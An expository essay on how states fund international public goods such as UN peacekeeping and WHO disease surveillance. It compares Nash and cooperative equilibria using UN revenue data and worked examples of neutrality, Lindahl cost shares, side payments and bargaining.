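# Nash and cooperative equilibria in how states fund international public goods

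## International public goods and how states pay for them

An international public good benefits many countries at once. One country's use of it takes nothing from the others, and it is hard to exclude countries that pay nothing. Early warning of epidemics is a standard example. Governments supply many such goods through organisations they own jointly, such as the United Nations (UN), the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, and they have to settle who pays. Each government gains from what the others contribute, so each has a reason to contribute less itself. Economists compare what states give when each follows its own interest with what they would give if they acted together to maximise their joint benefit.

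### What makes a good public

The economist Paul Samuelson set out the usual definition of a public good in 1954. *Cooperative Game Theory Model for Sustainable UN Financing* (Shami and Lazebnik, 2026) restates it as two properties. A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from using it. A street lamp has both properties, but a loaf of bread has neither, since whoever eats it leaves none for the next person and the baker can refuse to hand it over. Whether a public good is local, national or international depends on how far its benefits reach. A street lamp serves a street, an army serves a country, and the eradication of smallpox served everyone.

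Disease surveillance is the routine work of spotting outbreaks early. Clinics report unusual cases, laboratories identify the cause, and health authorities pass on the warning. Kenya can act on a warning without making it less useful to Brazil, so the good is non-rival. A government can keep a report secret, but it cannot deny other countries the benefit of stopping an outbreak at its source. Gaps in surveillance in one place also put other countries at risk. Hendra (2026), in *Cut to the Quick*, describes how recent aid cuts have weakened surveillance in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo and so hampered the effort to contain an Ebola outbreak there.

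Peacekeeping has the same two properties, though less clearly. The United Nations had 52,000 peacekeepers and civilian staff in 11 operations in 2025 (United Nations 2026). Where a mission maintains a ceasefire, fewer refugees cross the border, trade resumes and neighbouring armies can stand down. These benefits also reach countries that sent neither soldiers nor money, but they shrink with distance. Peace in South Sudan is worth more to Uganda than to Chile. Peacekeeping is still a public good, but countries value it very differently, and this strongly affects how much each will pay.

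Much of what international organisations do fits the definition of a public good only loosely. Of the $66 billion that UN bodies spent in 2024, $27.2 billion went on humanitarian aid, $21.3 billion on development assistance, $8.7 billion on peace operations, and $8.8 billion on what the UN classes as its global agenda and specialised assistance, which includes work on human rights and climate conventions (Tamonan 2026, *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations*). Food rations are rival goods, so famine relief is a public good only among the donors. If several governments want a famine to end, each gets what it wants whoever pays for the food. This doesn't hold for a government that mainly wants credit for providing the aid.

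### Why nobody can tax states

A national government funds public goods such as an army through compulsory taxes, because most residents would prefer that their neighbours pay. Residents owe the tax even if they think the army is too large, and courts can seize the wages of anyone who refuses to pay.

No authority has that power over governments. The closest equivalent to a tax is the dues that members owe an international organisation. Article 17 of the UN Charter requires all 193 members to contribute to the UN's expenses (Council on Foreign Relations, *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?*). The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) describes the payment as a legal obligation that a country accepts on joining. But the members decide the size of the budget themselves in the General Assembly, where each has a vote. In December 2025, after weeks of negotiation,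 the Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, 9% less than the year before.

Enforcement is weak as well. A member whose unpaid dues reach the total it owed for the previous two years can lose its vote in the General Assembly, according to the Pew Research Center's *How the United Nations is funded, and who pays the most* (2025), but no court or bailiff can force it to pay. A state can also leave an organisation, whereas a taxpayer would have to emigrate. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, and that month President Trump told federal agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies.

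UN officials can do little about any of this. The Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations*, written for the next Secretary-General, sorts reforms by who has the power to carry them out. It assigns prompt payment and the balance between compulsory and voluntary funding to the member states alone.

### Two benchmarks

Because no world government can tax states, the amount of an international public good depends on what governments choose to pay. Theory offers two reference points for judging that amount, the Nash equilibrium and the cooperative equilibrium.

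When each government decides alone how much to pay, it takes the others' payments as given and considers whether one more dollar of its own would bring its own country at least a dollar's worth of benefit. The payments form a Nash equilibrium when no government would gain by changing its payment while the others keep theirs the same. An extra dollar for disease surveillance protects everyone, but the government that spends it counts only the protection of its own people, so it stops paying while further spending would still be worthwhile for the world as a whole. Some governments will pay nothing and still enjoy the good, which economists call free riding. Others will engage in cheap riding, paying something but less than the joint benefit would justify.

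If governments instead add up the benefits to all of them and keep paying until another dollar would bring the group less than a dollar's worth of benefit, they reach a joint optimum. In this allocation, no state can be made better off without making another worse off. Where benefits can be added up in money, it is the allocation with the largest total net benefit.

The joint optimum determines how much of the good to provide, but not who should pay for it. Shami and Lazebnik point out that an efficient outcome need not be fair. In the best-known cooperative scheme, the Lindahl equilibrium, each state pays a share of the cost proportional to the value it places on an extra unit of the good. Shami and Lazebnik note that this scheme is efficient but can leave some participants worse off than they were when everyone acted alone. A government in that position has a sound reason to refuse, even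 if the world would gain from its agreement.

Governments may not behave as the first benchmark supposes. In their model of UN finance, Shami and Lazebnik assume but do not test that what states now give beyond their compulsory dues is already a Nash equilibrium. Governments may also give out of habit or solidarity, or to gain influence, and payment records can help to distinguish these motives.

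### Four ways for the money to arrive

In 1945, the UN did no peacekeeping, development or climate work, according to a study for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, but these areas now bring in most of its revenue. In its early years, the UN relied mainly on compulsory dues from its members. When these no longer covered its growing list of activities, governments began to fund some of them through voluntary contributions, starting with an early development scheme called the Expanded Program of Technical Assistance. Today, international organisations receive money through four main channels.

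Assessed contributions are compulsory dues that an organisation's members divide among themselves by a formula. For the UN's own budgets, the formula is based mainly on capacity to pay. Dues provided $6.5 billion of the UN Department of Peace Operations' $7.0 billion revenue in 2023, according to the UN MPTF Office (2025), which administers many of the UN's shared trust funds. The United States owes about 26% of the peacekeeping bill, China 24% and Japan 7%.

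Voluntary core contributions are gifts that the organisation may spend as it sees fit within its mandate. UNICEF, the UN's fund for children, received $1.35 billion in core contributions in 2023, more than any other UN body, but they made up only 15% of its revenue.

Earmarked contributions are gifts whose use the donor restricts, often to a single project or emergency. The World Food Programme, which feeds people in wars and famines, received $8.15 billion of its $9.12 billion as earmarked contributions in 2023. Donors can earmark more loosely by paying into a pooled fund that several UN bodies share and naming only a broad theme or a country, but these funds received just $2.8 billion of the $41 billion in earmarked money that year.

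A replenishment is a periodic round in which donors negotiate together and announce what each will pay into a fund over the next few years. The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN body that finances small farmers, raises money this way. Shami and Lazebnik describe the method as a cross between core funding and targeted funding, because the fund keeps much of its freedom over the money and donors can support a field they care about. Within the UN, only IFAD and the climate funds use replenishments. The largest fund that uses them is the World Bank's International Development Association, which lends and gives money to the poorest countries and whose income is not included in UN totals.

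Official statistics use slightly different categories. The UN Chief Executives Board (2024), a committee of the heads of UN organisations that compiles their accounts, lists assessed, voluntary core and earmarked contributions, and "revenue from other activities", which is money that organisations earn. UNOPS, which runs projects for other bodies for a fee, gets all its income this way. The board does not list replenishment separately, because replenishment is a way of collecting voluntary money. The board therefore lists IFAD's 2023 revenue as $349 million of core contributions, $258 million of earmarked contributions and $213 million of other income.

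Few organisations rely on a single funding channel. The Board distinguishes assessed organisations, whose members owe dues and may give more, from voluntary ones, to which nobody owes dues. The WHO is formally an assessed organisation, but in 2023 dues provided $494 million (15%) of its $3.34 billion income, while earmarked gifts provided $2.56 billion. The WHO is central to global disease surveillance, a textbook public good, and most of its income therefore depends on what individual donors choose to support.

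### The size and make-up of UN revenue

The latest full accounts of the UN system cover 2024. Tamonan uses the Chief Executives Board's statistics to put total revenue that year at $68.3 billion. The table shows his figures alongside those of the UN MPTF Office for 2023, with neither adjusted for inflation.

| Type of revenue | 2023, $ billion | 2024, $ billion | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
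| Earmarked contributions | 41.0 | 41.4 | 61% |
| Assessed contributions | 13.8 | 13.8 | 20% |
| Voluntary core contributions | 5.7 | 5.3 | 8% |
| Revenue from other activities | 7.1 | 5.3 | 8% |
| Total | 67.6 | 68.3 | |

The shares add up to less than 100% because about $2.5 billion of the 2024 total falls under none of the four headings. Total revenue rose in nominal terms only because of inflation. In real terms it fell by 1.9%, from $69.6 billion in 2023 (in 2024 prices). UN organisations record dues as income when payment is due, so the $13.8 billion includes money that some states have not yet paid.

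Most of the revenue comes from governments. In 2023 they paid 69% of it directly, and another 18% came through multilateral institutions such as the European Union, which governments largely finance.

Assessed contributions fell from 34% of UN revenue in 2010 to 18% in 2022. In dollars, they were close to the same in 2024 as in 2010, when they made up roughly $13.5 billion of the $39.6 billion total, although inflation has reduced the value of that sum. Earmarked contributions doubled from $20.3 billion in 2010 to $41 billion in 2023 and accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in UN revenue over that period. The United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Progress Report* (2026) finds that the money organisations can direct themselves, which consists of assessed and core voluntary contributions, fell from 44% of revenue in 2011 to 28% in 2024.

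The assessed share recovered from 18% to 20% because earmarked giving fell, not because governments had become more willing to pay compulsory dues. Earmarked giving had risen sharply in 2022, when donors passed extra budgets in response to the war in Ukraine, and it dropped by $8.6 billion the year after. Dues barely changed, so they made up a larger share of a smaller total.

The compulsory share of UN revenue may have risen again since 2024. Voluntary contributions have fallen much further than the 2024 accounts show, mainly because the United States closed most of its aid programme and other large donors cut theirs. Core contributions from the rich donor countries fell by 27% in 2025, the largest drop on record. Hendra puts contributions for the UN's development and humanitarian work at $45.2 billion in 2024, already 17% below their 2022 peak, and cites a projection of a further 12% fall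 in 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that tracks aid, reports that contributions to the multilateral system as a whole fell by 15% in real terms in 2024. If dues hold roughly steady while voluntary contributions shrink, the compulsory share will go on rising without any state having agreed to pay more.

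## What each state gives when it decides alone

Most UN revenue is voluntary. The standard model of how much a government gives when no one can force it to pay comes from Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). The model covers any group whose members pay separately for something they all use. Ley's *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1996) lists charities, families, foreign aid, military alliances and the global environment among its applications.

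### The choice a government faces

A country has income w. Its government gives g to the international public good and keeps the rest, c, for the country's own use, so w = c + g. Economists call c private consumption, although for a state it includes schools, roads and everything else that benefits only its own residents. The gifts of all countries add up to G, and each country benefits from all of G, whoever paid for it. A country's payoff depends only on c and G and rises with both.

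With the other countries' gifts fixed, the government keeps giving as long as another dollar of G is worth more to it than another dollar of consumption. As it gives, c falls and G rises, so another dollar of consumption becomes worth more to it and another dollar of G worth less. It stops when the two are worth the same, which is the model's first-order condition. If another dollar of G is worth less than a dollar of consumption even before the government has given anything, it gives nothing and free-rides.

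At the joint optimum, the values that all countries place on another dollar of spending add up to one dollar, a rule known as the Samuelson condition. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) compare this with what happens when governments decide alone in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. Each contributor then gives until its own value of another dollar of spending equals one dollar, so the contributors' joint value is two dollars if there are two of them and ten dollars if there are ten. The good is therefore undersupplied whenever at least two countries would still like more of it.

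### Example A: two equal countries

Suppose two countries each have an income of $10 billion and a payoff of ½ ln c + ½ ln G. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each extra dollar of c or G adds less to the payoff than the one before. With this payoff, another dollar of G is worth c/G dollars of consumption, and a government that gives anything keeps giving until c equals G.

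If the other country gave nothing, a government would give 5. If the other gave 4, it would give 3, leaving 7 for its own consumption and bringing total gifts to 7. A government cuts its gift by 50 cents for each extra dollar the other gives. Each government's gift is the best response to the other's only when both give 3.33. In this Nash equilibrium, each country consumes 6.67 and total gifts are 6.67.

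At the joint optimum each country gives 5 and the total is 10, so the Nash equilibrium supplies two-thirds of the efficient amount. The loss in payoff is much smaller than the shortfall in supply. Moving to the joint optimum raises each country's payoff from 1.90 to 1.96, the same gain as having 6% more of both goods at the Nash equilibrium. But neither government can be relied on to keep giving 5, because if one does, the other does best by giving 2.5.

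### When there is exactly one equilibrium

Bergstrom and colleagues proved that under weak assumptions the model has exactly one Nash equilibrium, so there is a single outcome to compare with the joint optimum. The most important assumption is normality, which means that a country with an extra dollar would spend part of it on consumption and part on the public good.

*Aggregative Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2003) gives a short proof that there is only one equilibrium total. For any total G, we can work out what each country must be giving if it is content with that total. In Example A a contributor is content when c = G, so its gift must be w − G, or zero if G is larger than w. These gifts shrink as G rises, so their sum over all countries also falls and can equal G at only one point. With two incomes of 10, the sum is 20 − 2G, which equals G at 6.67. The proof works for any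 number of countries, however much they differ.

There can be more than one Nash equilibrium if the public good is inferior, meaning that countries want less of it as they grow richer. Ley draws a case with three. Olson and Zeckhauser note that some equilibria may be unstable, so that a small disturbance pushes the group towards one country paying for everything. There is little reason to expect peace or disease control to be inferior goods.

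### More countries, larger shortfall

Now let n identical countries share the good, and let each put weight a on it, so that the payoff is (1 − a) ln c + a ln G. A government that decides alone gives until the benefit of another dollar to its own country, a/G, equals the benefit of the consumption it forgoes, (1 − a)/c. Since each of the n countries gives G/n, its consumption is w − G/n. Putting the two together gives

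G = anw / (n − a(n − 1)).

At the joint optimum, governments count the benefit to all n countries, so na/G must equal (1 − a)/c. The solution is G = anw, which means that each country gives the share a of its income. Dividing the Nash total by this amount gives the ratio of what governments supply to what they ought to supply:

1 / (n − a(n − 1)).

The table applies the formulas to countries with an income of 10.

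| Countries | Nash total (a = ½) | Joint optimum (a = ½) | Ratio (a = ½) | Ratio (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.67 | 10 | 67% | 53% |
| 5 | 8.33 | 25 | 33% | 22% |
| 10 | 9.09 | 50 | 18% | 11% |
| 50 | 9.80 | 250 | 4% | 2% |

Adding countries hardly increases the total. With a = ½, the total never exceeds 10, the income of a single country, while the efficient amount grows in proportion to the number of countries that benefit. Cornes and Hartley find that the total also rises little when the whole group grows richer. If each contributor on its own would spend half of any extra income on the public good, an extra dollar shared among ten of them raises the total by only about 9 cents, and among a hundred by about one cent. The total rises so little because when one government gives more, the others have a reason to give less.

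These percentages depend on the logarithmic payoff and on the countries being identical, so they are not estimates of how far funding for the UN or the WHO falls short. The shortfall shrinks as a, the weight on the public good, rises, and it disappears as a approaches 1 because governments then have almost no other use for the money.

### Why moving income between contributors changes nothing

Aid, trade agreements and debt relief all move income from one country to another. Warr (1983) proved in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* that such transfers don't change the supply of a public good as long as the money moves between contributors, a result economists call neutrality. Economists had previously assumed that supply would change, because some recipients would contribute more of an extra dollar than others. Example A shows how neutrality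 works and when it fails.

| Incomes | Gifts | Total G | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 3.33 and 3.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 and 6.67 |
| 8 and 12 | 1.33 and 5.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 and 6.67 |
| 5 and 15 | 0 and 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 and 7.5 |

If 2 units of income move from one country to another, the first can cut its gift by 2 and the second can raise its gift by 2. Each country's consumption and the total of the gifts then stay the same. Each government was content with that combination before the transfer, so it is content with it now.

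Warr's general proof allows countries to have different tastes. With prices fixed, each contributor's consumption depends only on G. If we add up the contributors' budgets, their total income minus G therefore equals the sum of their consumption at G. Individual incomes don't appear in this equation, so G doesn't depend on how income is divided among the contributors.

The argument holds only if the country losing money was giving at least that much to begin with. In Example A each country gives 3.33 at the start, so neutrality holds for transfers up to that size. If the transfer is 5, the poorer country stops giving after losing 3.33, and the remaining 1.67 comes out of its consumption. It would like to cut its gift below zero, in effect turning some of the other country's contribution into cash, but it can't. The richer country has 1.67 left after replacing the lost gift, and it spends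 half of that on the public good, which raises the total by 0.83, to 7.5.

This lowers the poorer country's payoff from 1.90 to 1.81 and raises the richer country's to 2.01, so the sum of the two payoffs goes up. Ley reports a proof by Itaya, de Meza and Myles (1997) that when countries have identical preferences, a little more inequality beyond the neutral range raises joint welfare in all but extreme cases, because it pays for more of a public good that is in short supply.

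A transfer of income can sometimes benefit even the countries that give it up. Suppose one country has an income of 20 and ten others have 9 each, all with the payoffs of Example A. The large country gives 10 and the others give nothing. If each of the ten now transfers 0.1 to the large country, its income rises to 21 and it gives 10.5. Each of the ten loses 0.1 of consumption but gains 0.5 of the public good, and all eleven countries are better off. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, trace this result to Cornes and Sandler and stress that it needs collective action. A single country that transferred 0.1 on its own would raise the total given to the public good by only 0.05 and be worse off.

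Neutrality also limits what compulsory dues can achieve. Suppose both countries in Example A owe dues of 2 to the organisation that supplies the good. Each cuts its voluntary gift from 3.33 to 1.33, and the total stays at 6.67. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) derive the same result for a government that taxes households to pay for something they already support. Its spending has an effect only once private gifts have fallen to zero. In Example A, dues would raise the total only if they exceeded 3.33 per country.

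### What breaks neutrality

The conditions are strict, and relations between states violate several of them.

Transfers between contributors leave the total unchanged only if a dollar buys the same amount of the public good whoever gives it. Peacekeeping doesn't meet this condition, since a battalion costs some countries far more than others. Suppose one country in Example A pays 1 for each unit of the good and the other pays 1.25. At equal incomes of 10, the total is 6. If the high-cost country gives 2 to the low-cost one, the total rises to 6.13 and both countries also consume more. Cornes and Hartley prove that a transfer from a high-cost contributor to a low-cost one always has these effects, provided both keep giving. They also find, in a two-country case, that a country ends up worse off when its cost falls from twice its partner's to the same level, because the partner responds by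 giving less.

*Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality also fails when countries take into account how their gifts affect the relative prices of private goods, even if all countries are identical. This matters most for large economies, whose spending can move world prices.

Warr's proof covers a single public good, but states pay for many. Faias and colleagues report that Cornes and Itaya (2010) showed neutrality still holds if the contributors to different goods overlap. Suppose France pays for disease surveillance, India pays for peacekeeping and Japan pays for both. If income moves from France to India, France spends less on surveillance, Japan fills the gap with money it was spending on peacekeeping, and India uses its extra income to replace that money. Without a country that pays for both, the transfer changes both totals.

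Neutrality also fails if governments value giving for its own sake, or gain influence or prestige from it. A dollar from another country is then not a perfect substitute for a dollar of their own, so they don't fully offset one another's gifts.

Laboratory evidence supports the result more strongly for the group's total than for individual gifts. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experiment that unexpectedly redistributed income within groups of subjects, sometimes making it more equal and sometimes less. The amount of the public good did not change, but individual subjects adjusted their gifts by less than the theory predicts. The subjects were spending an experimenter's money, so their behavior may not match that of finance ministries, which have to pass budgets and justify aid to voters.

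### Why the large pay more than their share

Neutrality works against the richer contributor. In Example A, the countries have incomes of 8 and 12, but both consume 6.67 because the richer one gives 44% of its income and the poorer one 17%. Faias and colleagues show that contributors with the same preferences always end up with the same payoff, however unequal their incomes. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) call this the exploitation of rich countries by poor ones, using "exploitation" in a technical sense, since the poorer country does not force anyone to contribute.

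Olson and Zeckhauser had already derived the pattern for military alliances in 1966. They imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, and first assume, for simplicity, that the amount a country has already spent doesn't affect its willingness to spend more. Each country then has a fixed target for total defence. Big Atlantis has the higher target because it has more to protect. It buys defence until it reaches its target, which is more than Little Atlantis wants, so Little Atlantis buys none.

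In reality, a country that has already spent heavily is more reluctant to spend more, which weakens the result but does not remove it. Suppose Big Atlantis has twice the population and twice the income of Little Atlantis, with the same income per head and the same tastes, and also pays twice as much for defence. People in both countries then have the same consumption and the same protection, so each person places the same value on a little more defence. Big Atlantis has twice as many people, so as a country it values the extra defence twice as much, but the cost is the same for both. Value therefore cannot equal cost in both countries. Big Atlantis will want to give more, or Little Atlantis less, and the burden shifts towards the larger ally.

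In Example A, if the two countries have incomes of 20 and 10 and give in proportion to income, their gifts are 6.67 and 3.33. Another dollar of the public good is then worth $1.33 to the large country and 67 cents to the small one. The large country therefore gives more and the small one less, until the large country gives 10 and the small one gives nothing.

With more countries, the same process produces a few contributors and many free riders. If ten countries have incomes of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, the Nash total is 6.8, against a joint optimum of 27.5, and only the four richest countries give anything. The richest gives 3.2, almost a third of its income, and the fourth richest gives 0.2, about 3%. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, proved that the fraction of contributors shrinks towards zero as the group grows. He took this as evidence against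 the model, at least for charity, where it fails to match even broad facts about who gives, and argued that a realistic account needs other motives. UN members differ greatly in size, so under the pure model a handful of them would provide nearly all of the organisation's voluntary funding.

The exploitation hypothesis rests on assumptions that Olson and Zeckhauser discuss. In their argument, a "large" state is one that places a high absolute value on the good. National income is only a rough guide to that, since a small state on a hostile border may value defence more than a large one an ocean away. The pattern disappears if countries spend all of any extra income on the public good, because they then don't cut back when an ally gives more. This can happen in an all-out war, as when Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces arrived in large numbers. The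 pattern also weakens when some benefits go only to the giver. Portugal, for example, raised troops for its own purposes, to fight the independence movement in Angola, and this may also have strengthened NATO.

The model also assumes that no government considers how others will react to its contribution. Olson and Zeckhauser thought this was roughly true of alliances, because a threat to stop defending an ally is hard to believe when carrying it out would strengthen the common enemy. They expected any bargaining to favour small states. A large state loses more by withholding its contribution and has less to gain from winning, since a small state can contribute only a little.

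### Example B: a large and a small country with rising costs

The analysis so far assumes that each unit a country contributes costs it the same. That fits gifts of money better than contributions in kind, such as soldiers or cuts in emissions, where the cheapest options go first and each further unit costs more. Chen and Zeckhauser (2016) model such cases in *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World*. They prove that exactly one equilibrium exists if the benefit of another unit never rises with the total contribution, M, and the cost of another unit rises with a country's own contribution, m.

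In a numerical example, one country is four times the size of the other. The big country's payoff is 4 ln M − m² and the small country's is ln M − 4m², where M is the total contribution and m is the country's own. The big country gets four times the benefit from any total, and because it has four times the resources, the same contribution costs it a quarter as much.

The big country contributes until its marginal benefit, 4/M, equals its marginal cost, 2m, so m = 2/M. For the small country, 1/M must equal 8m, so m = 1/(8M). The big country therefore contributes sixteen times as much as the small one, or four times as much relative to its size, whatever the total. Adding the two contributions and solving for M gives a total of 1.458, of which the big country supplies 1.372 and the small one 0.086.

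Unlike the poorer country in Example A, the small one never drops out, because its first unit costs it almost nothing. It contributes a little instead of free riding completely, and how little depends on how fast costs rise. If costs rose with the cube of the contribution instead of the square (m³ for the big country and 16m³ for the small one), the ratio would be eight to one. The faster costs rise, the closer the burden comes to being proportional. This agrees with Olson and Zeckhauser's remark that rising costs keep small countries' military spending above what their simplest case implies.

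Chen and Zeckhauser's general result also depends on how they define size. They count one country as larger than another if it would get more benefit relative to cost from the next unit when both contribute in proportion to their size. By this definition, the larger country must give more than its proportional share, so the hypothesis can be tested only by choosing a measure of size, such as national income, and checking whether countries that are larger by that measure give disproportionately more.

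At the equilibrium, the big country's payoff is −0.375 and the small country's is 0.347. The big country still does better by contributing than by withdrawing, since without its contribution the small one would supply only 0.354 units and the big country's payoff would fall to about −4.2. If the big country contributed 20% more and the small one doubled its contribution, both payoffs would rise, to −0.319 and 0.480, but neither country will make its increase alone.

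## What states would give if they maximised their joint benefit

### The Samuelson condition

The Samuelson condition marks the point where the two countries in Example B should stop raising their contributions.

Suppose first that countries pay in money and that a dollar buys a dollar's worth of the public good. France would give up to 70 cents of its own consumption to have one more dollar of the good, and Kenya would give up to 50 cents. If France pays 60 cents of that dollar and Kenya pays 40, both gain. Now suppose the two values are only 50 and 30 cents. The countries would then both gain by spending a dollar less, with France saving 60 cents and Kenya 40, because each would save more than the lost dollar of the good was worth to it. Some change can benefit both countries unless the two values add up to exactly one dollar.

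Calculus gives the same rule for any number of countries. Let country i have the payoff uᵢ(cᵢ, G), and let total income be W. An efficient allocation maximises the first country's payoff while every other country keeps some given payoff and all consumption plus G adds up to W. Put a weight λᵢ on each country's payoff, with λ₁ = 1, and let μ be the value of one more dollar of total income. The first-order conditions are

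λᵢ · ∂uᵢ/∂cᵢ = μ for every country, and Σ λᵢ · ∂uᵢ/∂G = μ.

Substituting the first into the second gives

Σ (∂uᵢ/∂G) / (∂uᵢ/∂cᵢ) = 1.

Each ratio is the amount of consumption that country i would give up for one more dollar of G.

The condition adds up values because users of a public good all get the same quantity but value it differently. With a private good such as bread, buyers all face the same price and choose different quantities, so the market adds up quantities instead. Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, a history of Samuelson's work on the subject, notes that earlier writers on public finance had already added up values in this way. Samuelson traced the theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian authors.

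In Example A, where each country has an income of 10, the condition holds whenever G is 10 and the two countries' consumption adds up to 10, whether they split it 5 and 5 or 9 and 1. Samuelson thought choosing among such points was a matter of ethics, and Hammond quotes his remark that it "is not a 'scientific' task of the economist".

When a country's marginal cost rises with its contribution, it matters who produces the good as well as how much is produced. Dijkstra and Nentjes (2020), in *Pareto-Efficient Solutions for Shared Public Good Provision*, distinguish two cases. If countries can pay one another, the sum of all marginal benefits must equal the marginal cost of every contributor. In Example B, 4/M + 1/M must therefore equal both 2m for the big country and 8m for the small one. The big country then contributes 1.414 and the small one 0.354, a total of 1.768. Payoffs in Example B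 are in money, so we can add them, and their sum rises from −0.03 at the Nash equilibrium to 0.35.

If countries cannot pay one another, each has to bear the cost of its own contribution, and the condition is weaker. The ratios of each country's marginal benefit to its own marginal cost must sum to one across the group. The Nash equilibrium does not meet even this condition, but many allocations do, including some in which one country's last unit costs far more than another's.

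These formulas assume that a unit of the good counts the same whichever state provides it. Where benefits spread unevenly, as they do with peacekeeping, *A Network Approach to Public Goods* (Elliott and Golub, 2020) relates the scope for joint gains to cycles in which each state's contribution benefits the next. For example, Uganda's border clinics might mainly protect Rwanda, Rwanda's might protect Burundi, and Burundi's might protect Uganda. The three states could then strike a bargain that no two of them could.

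### Lindahl's personal cost shares

In 1919 the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed a way to choose one efficient allocation and divide its cost. Applied to countries, his method has a coordinator quote each one a share of the cost, with the shares adding up to 100%. Each country replies with the amount of the good it would want at that share. If the replies differ, the coordinator raises the shares of the countries that asked for the most and lowers the others'. When all countries ask for the same amount, they have reached the Lindahl equilibrium.

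Each country asks for more of the good until the value it gets from another dollar of spending falls to its share of that dollar. The shares sum to one, so the values do too, which is the Samuelson condition. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2006), in *Existence, Uniqueness and Some Comparative Statics for Ratio- and Lindahl Equilibria*, prove that the standard model always has exactly one such equilibrium.

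In Example B, a country's share is the percentage of the total units that it has to produce. If the coordinator starts at 50% each, the big country asks for a total of 2.83 units and the small one for 0.71. At 80% and 20%, both ask for 1.768, so the big country gives 1.414 and the small one 0.354. These contributions also maximise the sum of the two payoffs. Chen and Zeckhauser show that the countries would reach the same point by trading contributions. The big country would offer four units for each one from the small country, and at that rate both would want the same trade.

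Dividing costs according to benefit is arguably fair, and Chen and Zeckhauser report that Lindahl meant it as a practical way to find just tax burdens for unequal taxpayers. But his method does not account for what each country could get without an agreement.

At the Lindahl equilibrium the big country's payoff rises from −0.375 to 0.279 and the small one's falls from 0.347 to 0.070. The small country gets more of the good, but it must contribute about four times as much as before, and the extra cost outweighs the benefit. Its threat to stay out is therefore credible. Chen and Zeckhauser stress that size alone gives it this advantage, since its people could be as rich and as exposed to the problem as those of the big country.

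### Side payments

The simplest remedy is for the big country to pay the small one. Moving from the Nash to the Lindahl equilibrium loses the small country 0.28 and gains the big one 0.65, so any payment between those figures leaves both better off. The contributions stay at 1.414 and 0.354, and the joint payoff stays at its maximum.

Countries that contribute cash don't need side payments, because they can change their shares of the total instead. Suppose the countries in Example A have incomes of 8 and 12. The efficient total is 10, and both countries are better off than at the Nash equilibrium if the poorer one pays between 2.44 and 3.56 and the richer one pays the rest. A dollar from either country buys the same amount of the public good, so shifting the burden between them wastes nothing. Side payments matter for contributions in kind, such as soldiers and emission cuts, because shifting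 the work from one country to another changes its cost.

Chen and Zeckhauser rule such payments out of their model because they doubt that voters would accept large transfers that directly benefit other countries. Dijkstra and Nentjes instead model indirect payments, in which a country meets part of its promise by paying another country to produce it, as in emissions trading. Countries with high costs buy from those with low costs until another unit costs every country the same. Because the buyer gets something for its money, its government may find the payment easier to defend at home.

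### Bargaining from the Nash outcome

The countries could also negotiate, knowing that they will return to the Nash equilibrium if talks fail. In a separate theory, John Nash proposed that such talks should end at the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. This is called the Nash bargaining solution. The product is zero if either side gains nothing, so neither side ends up with all the benefit. Nash derived the rule from properties that any reasonable solution ought to have. Dijkstra and Nentjes cite a proof by Rubinstein (1982) that two parties who take turns making offers end up close to this solution if little time passes between offers. With more than two parties, that result holds only for particular bargaining procedures.

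In Example B without side payments, bargaining leads the big country to contribute 1.623 and the small one 0.209. Compared with the Nash equilibrium, the big country gains 0.162 and the small one gains 0.084. With side payments, they would instead produce 1.414 and 0.354, as at the Lindahl equilibrium, and divide the joint gain of 0.376 equally. In Dijkstra and Nentjes' version, the big country would promise 1.58 units and pay the small one 2.83 per unit to make 0.165 of them.

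The result depends on where bargaining starts. Dijkstra and Nentjes contrast their findings with those of an earlier paper in which bargaining started from contributions of zero. Starting from zero favours a small country, because most of what a large country would have given anyway counts as a gain from the agreement. The Nash equilibrium is a more convincing starting point, because a government that knows its partner will give something in any case has no reason to treat zero as the alternative to a deal.

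### Lindahl prices for the addition only

Lindahl's method can start from the Nash equilibrium. Each country keeps its Nash contribution, and the coordinator quotes cost shares only for what the group adds to the total. Chen and Zeckhauser call the result the Cheap-Riding Efficient Equilibrium. No country ends up worse off than at the Nash equilibrium, because each can ask for no addition.

In Example B the big country adds 0.252, which is 67% of the combined increase, and its total contribution rises to 1.624. The small country adds 0.123, and its total rises to 0.209. The table compares this with the other outcomes. In the side-payment row, the countries are assumed to divide the joint gain equally.

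| Outcome | Big gives | Small gives | Total | Big's payoff | Small's payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.372 | 0.086 | 1.458 | −0.375 | 0.347 | −0.03 |
| Lindahl equilibrium | 1.414 | 0.354 | 1.768 | 0.279 | 0.070 | 0.35 |
| Lindahl contributions with a side payment | 1.414 | 0.354 | 1.768 | −0.187 | 0.535 | 0.35 |
| Bargaining, no side payment | 1.623 | 0.209 | 1.832 | −0.213 | 0.431 | 0.22 |
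| Cheap-Riding Efficient Equilibrium | 1.624 | 0.209 | 1.833 | −0.215 | 0.432 | 0.22 |

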